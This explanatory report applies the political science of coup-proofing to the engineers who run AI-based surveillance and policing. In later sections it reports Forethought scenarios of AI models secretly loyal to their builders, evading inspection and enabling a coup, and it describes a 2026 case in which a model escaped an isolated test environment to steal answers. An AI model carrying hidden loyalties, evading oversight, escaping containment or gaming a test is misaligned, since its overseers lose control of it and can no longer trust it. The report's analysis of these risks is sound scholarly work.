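# Coup-proofing and rulers who depend on AI operators

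## What is coup-proofing, and why might it apply to people who run AI systems?

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for what a ruler does to keep people inside his own state, especially soldiers, from overthrowing him. He may promote officers from his own clan, pay the army generously, jail commanders he distrusts, or keep a second armed force near the palace in case the regular army turns on him. Rulers have reason to do this, since coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015).

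Nearly all of this research deals with generals, colonels and palace guards. But many states now use software and machines for part of their surveillance, censorship, policing and armed force. This automated enforcement needs a different staff, the AI operators who build, update, supply, secure and run the systems. If a ruler came to depend on them as earlier rulers depended on their guards, they might use their control to take power or give it to a rival (an insider takeover). They might also withhold, delay or degrade the systems without wanting power themselves (obstruction). The worry already has a nickname, "digital praetorians", after the guards who murdered and replaced Roman emperors. No regime yet relies entirely on automated enforcement, so nobody can study the question directly. The available evidence is a large literature on armies, a smaller one on technical staff, and reasonable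 inference from both.

### Coups and coup-proofing

Scholars long disagreed about which events to count as coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and found that some counted only soldiers as perpetrators, while others included any organized faction, even mercenaries. Under their definition, now widely used, a coup attempt must target the chief executive, and its perpetrators must come from "the military or other elites within the state apparatus". The attempt must also be illegal and overt, but it need not cause any deaths, and most attempts don't.

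Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes several similar kinds of events. When Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor rations, it was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. The Ugandan dictator Idi Amin's fall in 1979 counts as a foreign conquest because Tanzania's army drove him out. The Iranian coup of 1953 stays on the list because Iranians carried it out, even if the CIA backed them. Powell and Thyne also removed 52 self-coups, in which a leader seizes extra powers for himself, from their candidates. They excluded plots and rumors because governments have an incentive to invent them to justify emergency rule.

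Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, the Soviet plotters who sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne still update their list of coup attempts, and added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

Civilians can attempt coups too, which is the important point for engineers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. A definition limited to soldiers would have excluded him. His failure also shows that soldiers dominate the subject because civilians have usually needed their help to succeed.

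The idea of coup-proofing comes from Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wanted to explain why Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq eight years after losing the Gulf War. Coups had been common in the region. He counted 55 attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful, and Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then attempts in Syria and Iraq dropped sharply. Quinlivan used "coup-proofing" to mean everything a regime does to keep its military from staging a coup, and he found the same elements in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Rulers filled critical posts through family, ethnic and religious ties. They built an armed force parallel to the regular army. They set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another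 and reported to the leader through separate channels. Quinlivan adds two elements that readers tend to forget, which are that the regimes encouraged technical expertise in the regular army and that they found the money to pay for all these measures.

The parallel force had to be loyal, well armed and close enough to fight disloyal troops around the few places that matter in a coup, but it did not have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia posted its regular army to the frontiers and placed its National Guard, which recruited from tribes with old ties to the ruling family, between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single brigade when war with Iran began in 1980. Even as that brigade went into battle at Khorramshahr, the regime sent one unit back to protect Baghdad.

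Quinlivan also calculated how large a security force Syria's ruling Alawite minority could supply. Alawites made up 12 percent of the population, and if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per thousand Syrians. The United States had slightly more than 2 uniformed police per thousand, while a government fighting an insurgency, as in Northern Ireland, might need 20. A trusted minority could thus police a hostile country only by enlisting almost all its own men. Software that reduced the number of people needed to watch the population would loosen that limit, provided the minority included people able to run it.

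The neat pattern makes the effect of coup-proofing look more certain than it is. Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases don't show which measures kept rulers in power, or how many rulers took the same measures and fell anyway. A later article, *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, used data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and was more guarded. It found that sophisticated measures end runs of repeated coups and give the ruler more time, but that the general risk stays high. Still, neither Saddam nor Syria's Hafez al-Asad fell to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam, and Asad died in office. Quinlivan argues that coup-proofing also left armies unable to use their full strength against foreign enemies.

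### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs guards because he has enemies, but guards strong enough to protect him can also overthrow him. If he weakens them, he exposes himself to those enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they usually conclude that the risk of a coup is greatest when a grave threat forces the ruler to build a powerful army.

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual conclusion is wrong, and they built a small mathematical model to show why. A ruler appoints a general of competence θ and gives him resources m, so that θm is the strength of his force. The ruler's own guard has strength 1. If the general attempts a coup, he wins with probability θm/(θm + 1). Whoever commands the army must then face a threat of size T from outside the government, either a foreign army or a rebellion, and the general beats it with probability θm/(θm + T). He values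 supreme power at 1 and his present position at b, and a coup attempt costs him c whether or not it works. Comparing the two expected payoffs, he stays loyal when

T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)].

In an example with invented numbers, the general's force is four times as strong as the ruler's guard, his present position is worth 0.3, and a coup subtracts 0.2 from his payoff. He then rebels if the threat is smaller than 6 and stays loyal if it is larger. Against a threat of size 2, loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.33, so he rebels. Against a threat of size 10, loyalty is worth 0.09 and a coup only 0.03, so he stays loyal. The coup would still subtract the full 0.2, and he would probably lose the throne to the enemy. A serious common enemy therefore makes the general safer to employ, and the ruler can give him more.

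When ruler and general both know the size of the threat, no coups occur in the model. The ruler picks the ablest general from a group with much to lose, and limits his resources if necessary to keep him loyal. The country may end up badly defended, but the ruler is safe. The dilemma arises when only the general knows how large the threat is, because the ruler must then guess how much to give the army. If he guesses that the threat is small, he gives the army little, and it stays loyal but cannot cope if the threat is large. If he guesses that the threat is large, he gives the army more, and the general has both the means and the motive to rebel if the threat turns out to be small.

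Scholars disagree about whether rulers are better off with less able subordinates. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that rulers deliberately choose them because able subordinates are better at judging when betrayal pays. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes their work on dictators and their viziers as the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off. McMahon and Slantchev respond that a ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence, so he does better with a capable general on a tight budget. It is doubtful that this holds for technical staff. A ruler can withhold tanks from a clever general, but it is harder to see what he could withhold from a clever administrator whose job requires access.

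The knowledge gap seems wider with AI operators than with soldiers. A ruler can inspect a tank regiment and get some idea of what it could do, but he will usually know less than his engineers about what a surveillance system can detect. If the system is also his main source of news about unrest, they know more about the threat as well. This is an inference, and it calls for caution because McMahon and Slantchev's model assumes that the same resources work equally well for defending the ruler and for overthrowing him. They admit that submarines and fighter jets fit this assumption badly, and a censorship filter may too. The analogy with guards is stronger for systems that direct armed force or track the ruler's own officials.

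Besides staging a coup, a general who wants his ruler gone can stand aside while an uprising or a rebellion removes him, an option that Paine (2022) adds in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to save the old ruler, even if they would never have moved against him themselves. Paine concludes that a competent army is loyal only when it faces a radical movement that threatens to destroy the whole elite. McMahon and Slantchev hold that a bigger threat is enough to make the army loyal, while Paine gives more weight to who would suffer if the ruler's opponents won.

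His argument applies fairly easily to engineers, perhaps more easily than the fear of a coup does. Any new government will want working databases, networks and cameras, so the people who run them can expect to keep their jobs. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels tend to last, because leaders and commanders who fought a long war together can believe each other's promises to share power. A government that hires its engineers by public tender has no such history with them, so it probably can't rely on the same trust.

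### Four methods

Rulers have tried four kinds of coup-proofing. One is loyal selection, which means giving the posts from which a coup could start to people who would lose out if the ruler fell. When a ruler chooses people from his own ethnic, sectarian or kin group, scholars call this ethnic stacking. Saddam Hussein's reliance on men from his home town of Tikrit is a standard example.

Payoffs are salaries, budgets and privileges that make loyalty worth more. In the model above, they work like a higher b, so a general needs better odds of success before he will risk a coup.

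In a purge, a ruler removes officials he thinks threaten him by dismissing, arresting or killing them. Quinlivan dates Saddam's presidency from June 1979. In July, Saddam began a massive purge of his own party and its ruling council.

Counterbalancing divides armed power among forces that don't share a chain of command, so that one can resist another. Rulers usually do this with parallel security forces, such as presidential guards, militarized police or militias. De Bruin (2021), summarizing her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, reports that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but can provoke new attempts.

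Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa and found that the best protection depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers make the attempt, because the two groups have different motives and opportunities. Anyone who wants to apply the four methods to AI operators has to ask which operators have which motives and opportunities.

### Who the AI operators are

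Some operators train the models that recognize faces, transcribe calls or flag messages. They have to keep updating these models after the system goes live because people find ways around them. Chinese internet users used to write "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official word for censorship, and only human moderators could catch it. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, newer models can recognize such hints themselves, but people still train them and decide the most sensitive political cases. If those people stopped working, the system would probably keep running but slowly get worse.

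Administrators control who may use a system, what each user can see, and who may change it. There may be very few of them, and they may be junior. A coup-proofing ruler knows the names of his division commanders but is less likely to know who administers his camera network.

Others run the data centers and the pipelines that carry camera images, passport records and phone locations to the models. They are like an army's supply corps, because a model without fresh data or electricity is useless, no matter who formally commands it.

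Any of these people may work for an outside company. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six systems in six countries from conception to present use, and found that governments had bought most of them from private vendors or developed them jointly with private firms. The exceptions were Lavender, which a unit of the Israeli military built to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and a welfare-fraud checker in Amsterdam. The six cases were chosen partly because enough public documents existed in English, so they cannot show how common outside supply is worldwide, but they do show that private companies help supply policing systems in both democracies and autocracies.

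The police officer who receives an alert and makes the arrest is a user of the system, not an operator. With automated enforcement as it is in 2026, rulers still need both.

### How far states have automated enforcement

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the use of AI in repression has spread widely since 2021, when a small number of repressive states led by China accounted for most of it. The paper counts 91 countries above the mean level of digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. The rise in the mean from 0.12 to 0.16 is more informative, because the number of countries above a changing mean is a poor measure of the overall level. Both figures also cover internet shutdowns and disinformation, much of which needs no AI.

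Russia better shows how far automation has gone and how uneven it is. The Insider reports that, as of May 2026, only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million video cameras, or about a million, were connected to AI. Other counts differ. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that the digital ministry expected 5 million cameras by 2030, all connected to AI, so the ministry presumably counts fewer kinds of camera. Moscow is far ahead of the rest of the country. *Surveillance of the population*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, cites a figure of around 230,000 cameras in the capital in July 2024, a third of them linked to facial recognition. In the days after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's funeral in March 2024, police detained several people whom they had reportedly identified from camera footage or online videos.

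Private firms do much of the work. NtechLab, a partner of the state defense conglomerate Rostec, makes face-recognition software that runs in more than 70 Russian regions, according to Rostec (2026). In one NtechLab project, another company, Netvision, connected 1,600 cameras to a single information center for the police and emergency services. Police in Novosibirsk region detained more than 8,000 people over three years with the help of NtechLab's software, almost 4,000 of them in the first ten months of 2026, according to ComNews' *Искусственный интеллект NtechLab помог найти более 8 тысяч преступников в Новосибирской области* (2026). Rostelecom, the national telecom company, was seeking thousands of licenses for an outside firm's video software, with modules that detect people, faces, vehicles and drones, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» заплатит 33 миллиона за ИТ-систему, созданную экс-главой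 региональных МФЦ* (2026).

Interception of calls and internet traffic works in a similar way. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, uses a system called SORM, which copies traffic directly from telecom providers. The investigative journalist Andrey Zakharov explained in Veridica's *The Surveillance State* that an FSB officer tells each provider which company's equipment to install. These private companies, including Norsi-Trans and Citadel, belong to former FSB officers, and the family of the service's first deputy director holds a stake in Citadel. Zakharov also thinks Russians overrate the system. The FSB cannot read much of the copied traffic because it is encrypted, and badly paid police officers sell the data they can access.

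The FSB relied on outside skill for a project called Pauk ("spider"). One of its departments hired Mikord, an IT company in Kazan, to build an AI system that would monitor the media, pick out activists and forecast protests. The Insider reports that the developers could not make it work, the project stopped, and duty officers went on compiling their daily summaries with their existing tools. The FSB could be left without the system even if everyone at Mikord was loyal. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, found that they also depend on imported chips, which Russia does not control.

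Other countries have automated particular tasks further. According to The Insider, Iran's cameras identify women without headscarves, and the system then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses without direct police involvement. This is close to enforcement without guards, though it is limited to penalties that a computer can impose.

People are still involved when a state decides to detain or kill someone, though sometimes only barely. In Xinjiang, where Chinese police have built a vast data system to monitor the Uyghur minority, Sania and colleagues found that advanced cameras gather the data but fairly simple rules select the people whom officials detain. They also cite investigative reports that Israeli analysts spent only 20 seconds checking each target proposed by the Lavender system. The Israeli military says analysts verify that targets meet legal criteria. If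 the reports are right, the human check had become close to a formality, and much of the decision had passed to whoever built and tuned the system.

### What the coup statistics cover

The statistics on coup-proofing concern soldiers. De Bruin's evidence covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, and she limits her conclusions to traditional military coups. None of the research described above counts how often system administrators have turned on a ruler, or estimates how pay, purges or rival teams affect the odds that they will.

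Existing lists of coups might not record such an event either. An administrator in an interior ministry who joined an open attempt to unseat the president might qualify under Powell and Thyne's definition, as Mamadou Dia did. An employee of a private supplier who did the same with no accomplice inside the state would not. A team that let the cameras fail during an uprising would not qualify either, because it would have made no overt attempt to unseat anyone.

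## Does automated enforcement free a ruler from his guards or tie him to his engineers?

A ruler who relies on force still has to persuade the people who supply it. David Hume wrote that an emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". Svolik (2012) opens the chapter *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* with this remark.

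Some researchers expect automation to give rulers a degree of obedience that guards never have, because cameras and drones have no political loyalties. Others expect rulers to become dependent on, and vulnerable to, the engineers who keep the machines running. No existing cases can settle the question, so the answer depends largely on what each side assumes about the machines and the people who run them.

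### Machines that cannot refuse

Even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce revenue, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would end this reliance, because a leader could replace these people with systems that obey only him.

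This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising and the army buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state says that, as commander-in-chief, he wants the robots to follow his orders. The army is in a hurry, and its suppliers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

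The whole army does not have to consist of machines, either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Its report is mainly about leaders who use such systems to seize power, including in democracies, but the same reasoning applies to a dictator who wants to keep it. A modest number of obedient machines in the capital might serve the purpose of the parallel forces that Quinlivan described. The ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped him to power, and strikes would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work.

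*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks that security forces place on a ruler. If he antagonizes them, or does too much harm to the part of the population he recruits them from, they can overthrow him or stand by while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organizations or individually. The paper predicts that automation will weaken both checks, but doesn't claim it will abolish them. It compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they barely tax them.

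AI is already replacing some state media workers on a small scale. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) pairs her protest with an October 2024 remark by Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, that a growing number of its anchors did not exist and were generated by AI. Such anchors need no salary and will not protest on air. Officials have also described replacement on a larger scale. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of his country's officials.

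A newsreader is easier to replace than a riot squad, however, because she supplies only a face and a voice, while the squad supplies force. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats much better surveillance, but they still rely on coercion, and the men who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. A ruler in 2026 can dismiss some of his censors, but he still has to keep his police happy. Forethought's argument does not really conflict with Lian's, because it concerns AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

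### Whom the machines obey

A dictator drawn to automated enforcement should also worry about Forethought's other warning, that the builders of an AI system could make it secretly loyal to somebody else while it appeared to serve the state. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to do this. He might first replace his own engineers with obedient AI systems, then have those systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army might eventually buy and arm a later model that still had it.

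Inspectors might miss a secret loyalty if they have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to the training data and the model's internals. As of April 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought that inserting a secret loyalty took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Both obstacles shrink if AI does the work and no colleagues are involved.

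Automated enforcement changes the kind of risk a ruler faces more than the amount. Soldiers vary in their loyalty, and most are lukewarm, so a plotter has to win them over a few at a time. Copies of one AI model all obey the same person. If that person is the ruler, he is safer than rulers who relied on soldiers. If it is the person who trained the model, the ruler has no loyal forces to fall back on. Someone has to control the AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues attach a similar condition to their account of why AI appeals to rulers. They write that AI systems do not form independent power bases "if successfully controlled".

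### The new praetorians

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) is about the people who operate a ruler's automated enforcement. It summarizes and extends an article that Gunitsky, a political scientist, wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Gunitsky accepts much of the case for automation. A ruler can use AI to escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence, either by watching his subordinates more closely or by doing without them.

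His objection is that engineers and data scientists have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to evaluate. A dictator who automates to stop depending on unreliable people therefore comes to depend on a much smaller group whom he understands less well. These people, whom Gunitsky and Schneier call the new digital praetorians, can influence which threats the system flags, which reports reach him, what the censors suppress and whom the police arrest.

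Even a dictator with an engineering degree would still have difficulty judging his engineers' work. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags many harmless people and causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the ruler. At a low threshold, the system flags 90 percent of the plotters and 1 percent of everyone else, or 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. At a higher threshold, it flags half of the plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else, or 500 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. An engineer who raises the threshold hides 400 plotters, but he also spares about 90,000 innocent people, saves the police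 a great deal of work and makes each alert about five times as likely to be correct. A loyal engineer might recommend the same change for those reasons, so even a ruler who understood every line of the code could not infer the engineer's motive from the setting.

An army presents this problem too, since a general can always find military reasons for moving a regiment. But people can see that the regiment has moved.

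### Does need give them power?

People do not always gain power over a ruler who needs them. Rulers need farmers, for example, but have seldom feared them. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) explains how soldiers gain power from being needed. Dictators must deter the people they exclude from power, and only the military can defeat an organized and potentially violent mass movement. The military exploits this position to demand more autonomy and a say in policy, and it may intervene if the ruler goes back on the bargain.

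Svolik's model implies that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is moderate, and Svolik reports that data on many cases support this. A ruler who faces little opposition does not need the army enough to give it leverage. One who faces a very dangerous opposition gives the army what it wants, so it has no reason to move against him. When the threat is moderate, he needs the soldiers enough that they can make demands he resents, but not enough to concede them, and both sides may push the dispute until the army intervenes. In McMahon and Slantchev's account, by contrast, a larger threat makes a general steadily safer to employ.

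Technical staff gain leverage over a ruler as he gets rid of the people who could do the work by hand. When Pauk, the FSB's protest-forecasting project, failed, the contractor's engineers had nothing to bargain with, because duty officers could still write the daily summaries without them. The engineers would have been in a much stronger position if the FSB had already dismissed those officers. The savings that make automation attractive come from dismissing such people, which also makes the ruler depend on his engineers. This applies an argument about soldiers to engineers by inference, but it suggests that outsiders can judge how powerful a regime's operators are by asking how long it could manage without them.

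In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) formally model the security agencies that stop opponents from organizing in the first place, whose work is closer to that of AI operators. In the model, an agency can serve itself through politics, using its political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, or through corruption, enriching itself in ways that don't affect the ruler's share.

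In Dragu and Przeworski's model, a ruler and the agency whose job is to keep him in power both do better when the agency is tempted only by politics than when it can choose between politics and corruption. The ruler is also more likely to survive. This is surprising, because one would expect him to prefer an agency that steals to one that competes with him for power. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that chances for corruption distort the agency's incentives.

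If this finding carries over to AI operators, one who bargains for a bigger budget may be less dangerous than a bored administrator who sells phone records. Russian police officers in Zakharov's account already sell data, and people with deeper access have more to sell. The finding comes from a model, not from a count of fallen regimes. Still, it is useful because the comparison with the Roman guard draws attention only to ambition.

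Many rulers will also depend on foreign companies to run their automated enforcement, because few autocracies can build the most advanced AI themselves. Gunitsky gives the example of a giant data center in Abu Dhabi, the flagship AI project of the United Arab Emirates, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Rulers have long used foreign guards as a precaution against coups, as the Byzantine emperors did with the Varangian Guard. A foreign company, however, answers to its own government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the AI company Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A regime that had built its policing on those models would have lost them even if every engineer had been loyal.

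### What engineers could do without troops

The main weakness in comparing engineers to the Praetorian Guard is that the guards were armed, whereas engineers command no troops. What engineers could do to a ruler depends on whether they want to rule, help somebody else rule, or merely stop working for him.

Engineers who wanted power for themselves would need armed machines they controlled or soldiers who obeyed them, and automated enforcement as it exists in 2026 gives them neither. A camera network can find a colonel but cannot arrest him. The operators of a system like Iran's could presumably block his bank account, but that would not physically stop him from reaching the palace. Mamadou Dia failed for lack of soldiers even though he was prime minister, and engineers would start from a weaker position.

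Forethought describes how the obstacle might disappear in a scenario set in 2030. The head of the only major American AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and has them build a secret loyalty into every later model. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communications that run on those models, and combat robots surround the White House while the generals are powerless to stop them. Each step depends on the one before. The scenario requires a single dominant project, outsiders who fail to detect the loyalty, and an army so automated that its remaining soldiers cannot resist. It is coherent, but a state that bought its weapons from several suppliers or kept a few human brigades would interrupt it.

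Forethought also recommends that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that humans control and that does not rely on the AI behaving as intended. Such a switch would still leave a dictator dependent on other people. If someone else holds it, he must trust that person as he would a guard, and if he holds it himself, he must trust the engineers who tell him it works.

A deal with a challenger requires much less. The challenger already has armed men and mostly needs time, which the engineers can give him. Gunitsky's example is the mutiny of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men toward Moscow. Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler will get such news from software that sorts intercepted calls and camera images, and engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay or withhold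 it. Gunitsky also notes that the Praetorian Guard got rid of Nero by abandoning him for a rival.

The guards had gone over to Galba because they were promised a large bounty. He refused to pay it, and in January 69 they murdered him. Engineers who help a challenger also risk being cheated, but they cannot retaliate by force as the guards did. Withholding their work from the new ruler would give them some leverage, but by then he would have soldiers in the building and a strong interest in finding replacements. Paine's argument about competent armies makes a deal look even less attractive. If engineers can expect any new government to keep them on, they have little to fear from a change of ruler, but also little reason to risk their lives to bring one about.

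Obstruction is the easiest way for engineers to act against a ruler. They need no armed partner and perhaps no conspiracy, since one person can work slowly. Obstruction is also hard to prove, because complicated systems often fail for innocent reasons. Like an army's refusal to leave its barracks, it matters most when the ruler most needs the system to work, such as during a mass protest or an armed advance.

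The same secrecy limits what engineers can gain. A general who wants concessions can let the ruler see his tanks. Hiding his obstruction protects an engineer, but it wins him no concessions because the ruler does not know there is anyone to bargain with. If he reveals himself to bargain, the ruler can have him arrested. Hidden obstruction therefore suits people who want the ruler gone, or who do not want to be responsible for deaths, better than people who want concessions. Rulers may also get better at detecting it. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who slow-walk, leak or refuse to cooperate.

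So while people still do most of the fighting, obstruction is the most likely of the three outcomes, followed by deals, and then the classic praetorian outcome, in which the guards seize the throne or sell it. That order would change if machines took over much of the fighting.

### What control of communications is worth

Deals are worth more if coups depend on information rather than firepower. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh argues that they depend heavily on information. He collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, and studied Ghana's coups and the failed Soviet coup of 1991 in detail. The Soviet plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, so they did not fail for lack of weapons.

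Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that it is hard for an officer to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and extremely dangerous for him to pick the wrong side. He therefore tries to guess what his fellow officers will do, while they try to guess what he will do. The winner is the side that everyone expects to win. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a summary of the theory, gives this as the reason plotters have so often seized the main radio station. They want to convince the rest of the military that almost everybody already supports them and that any resistance is minor.

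A small example with invented numbers shows how much a belief can do. Suppose an officer gains 1 if he backs a coup that succeeds and loses 6 if he backs one that fails, since he may be shot. If he stays with the ruler, he loses 2 when the coup succeeds and nothing when it fails. Let p be his estimate of the chance that it succeeds. Backing the coup is worth p − 6(1 − p) to him, and staying loyal is worth −2p, so he joins when

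p − 6(1 − p) > −2p, that is, when p > 2/3.

At p = 0.25 he stays loyal without much thought. If a broadcast persuades him that the true figure is 0.8, he joins, although both choices still look bad to him (−0.4 for joining, −1.6 for staying loyal). His decision gives other officers a reason to raise their own estimates. No soldier has fired a shot, and the balance of weapons on the morning of the coup was the same in both cases.

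Singh's theory separates two kinds of control that AI operators might have. Those who run surveillance influence what the ruler knows. They can give plotters a few more hours before he reacts, but that doesn't change what officers believe about each other. Those who run broadcasting or military communications can reach the officers themselves, and Singh thinks the contest is over those beliefs. Radio is especially good for this because everyone who hears an announcement knows that the others have heard it too, which isn't true of an alert on one commander's screen.

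Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Plotters gain control of it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would work better than any radio station that plotters have ever captured, since officers would be in the habit of trusting the adviser. The system is hypothetical, and a ruler could avoid the danger by not letting his officers depend on a single adviser.

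If communications fail during a coup, the officer in the example has only his earlier belief to rely on, and at p = 0.25 he stays loyal. A blackout may therefore help the ruler, unless officers take the silence as a sign that the ruler has lost. Engineers can help a challenger more by transmitting his message than by breaking the system, but to do so they have to choose a side publicly.

Singh finds a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to appear in control and certain to win. Some of the causation may run the other way, because plotters with many troops can more easily take a radio station and sound confident on air. A broadcast also has to be believable, since officers can check its claims by telephoning others or looking outside. An engineer who controlled every screen in the capital might tip a contest between two armed factions, but he could hardly create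 an armed faction where none existed.

### How long rulers will need engineers

All of this assumes that machines cannot maintain themselves. Gunitsky says only that they will not do so "for the foreseeable future", and a prominent AI researcher told him that they soon would. AI can already do some technical work that used to need specialists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Raghavan and Schneier report in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that some of these weaknesses were in operating systems and internet infrastructure, where thousands of developers had missed them.

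Finding flaws in software is a different job from the daily maintenance of an interior ministry's old databases and fifteen kinds of camera. But if AI learns to do that maintenance too, the ruler's engineers may have power over him for years rather than generations.

Even if AI replaced the engineers and wrote all the code, the ruler would still depend on whoever decides who may change the system and what it should do. If the model came from abroad, he would also depend on a foreign company with its own interests. The AI itself might act in ways he did not intend. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) recounts a July 2026 case in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model broke out onto the internet and into another company to steal the answers. It was only trying to pass the test, not to gain power, but a ruler would have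 reason to worry if his surveillance system treated its instructions the same way.

As AI does more of the engineering, the human staff shrinks before it becomes unnecessary. Each remaining administrator then controls more, so it takes fewer people to obstruct the ruler. But a ruler who cannot vouch for a thousand engineers might know ten personally, and could perhaps choose all ten from his relatives.

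## Can a ruler staff AI systems with his own ethnic group, kin or party?

Quinlivan found that rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave critical posts to relatives and to men of their own tribe or sect. A ruler who chose his last ten engineers from his relatives would be doing the same. This method has helped some families hold power for decades, but it has also provoked coups and civil wars. It is harder to fill engineering posts this way than military ones, because a small group usually has plenty of men who can guard a palace but may have very few who can run a face-recognition system.

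### Why shared identity might secure loyalty

A ruler cannot see whether an officer is loyal, but he can learn the man's surname, accent and home village. These are useful signals if members of the ruler's own group are loyal more often than others. Members have a further reason to be loyal once the rest of the country blames the whole group for the regime, because they expect to lose their jobs, their property or even their lives if the ruler falls. They may defend him even if they dislike him. Changing sides would protect them less than it would protect an officer who has only taken the ruler's money, because they were born into the group and cannot leave it.

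Choosing staff from the ruler's own group protects him much better against outsiders than against his relatives. If one member of the group replaces another as ruler, the group stays in power and most of its members lose nothing. Hafez al-Asad took over Syria in 1970 by deposing Salah Jadid, a fellow Alawite, and in 1984 Asad's brother Rifaat sent troops into Damascus to try to succeed him. AI operators chosen from the ruler's group would likewise have little reason to help a rebel from another group, but might well help the ruler's nephew.

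### Stacking can provoke coups

African rulers often tried to build ethnic armies after independence. Harkness (2018), in *Statistical Tests*, used archival data she compiled to compare countries, and found that those whose rulers built an ethnic army when the officer corps was already diverse had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others. The likely reason is that officers from the other groups can see their careers ending while they still command troops, so they have a motive to act before the ruler replaces them.

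Some of those attempts might have happened anyway, since a ruler who already feared his officers had more reason to replace them. But dismantling an ethnic army is dangerous too, which suggests that the threat to careers matters. Harkness's *When Soldiers Rebel* describes Kenya's only coup attempt, which came after Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu. Moi began dismantling the ethnically stacked forces he had inherited, starting with the high command. Luo and Kikuyu junior officers then seized Nairobi airport, the Voice of Kenya radio station and other public buildings before loyal army units defeated them.

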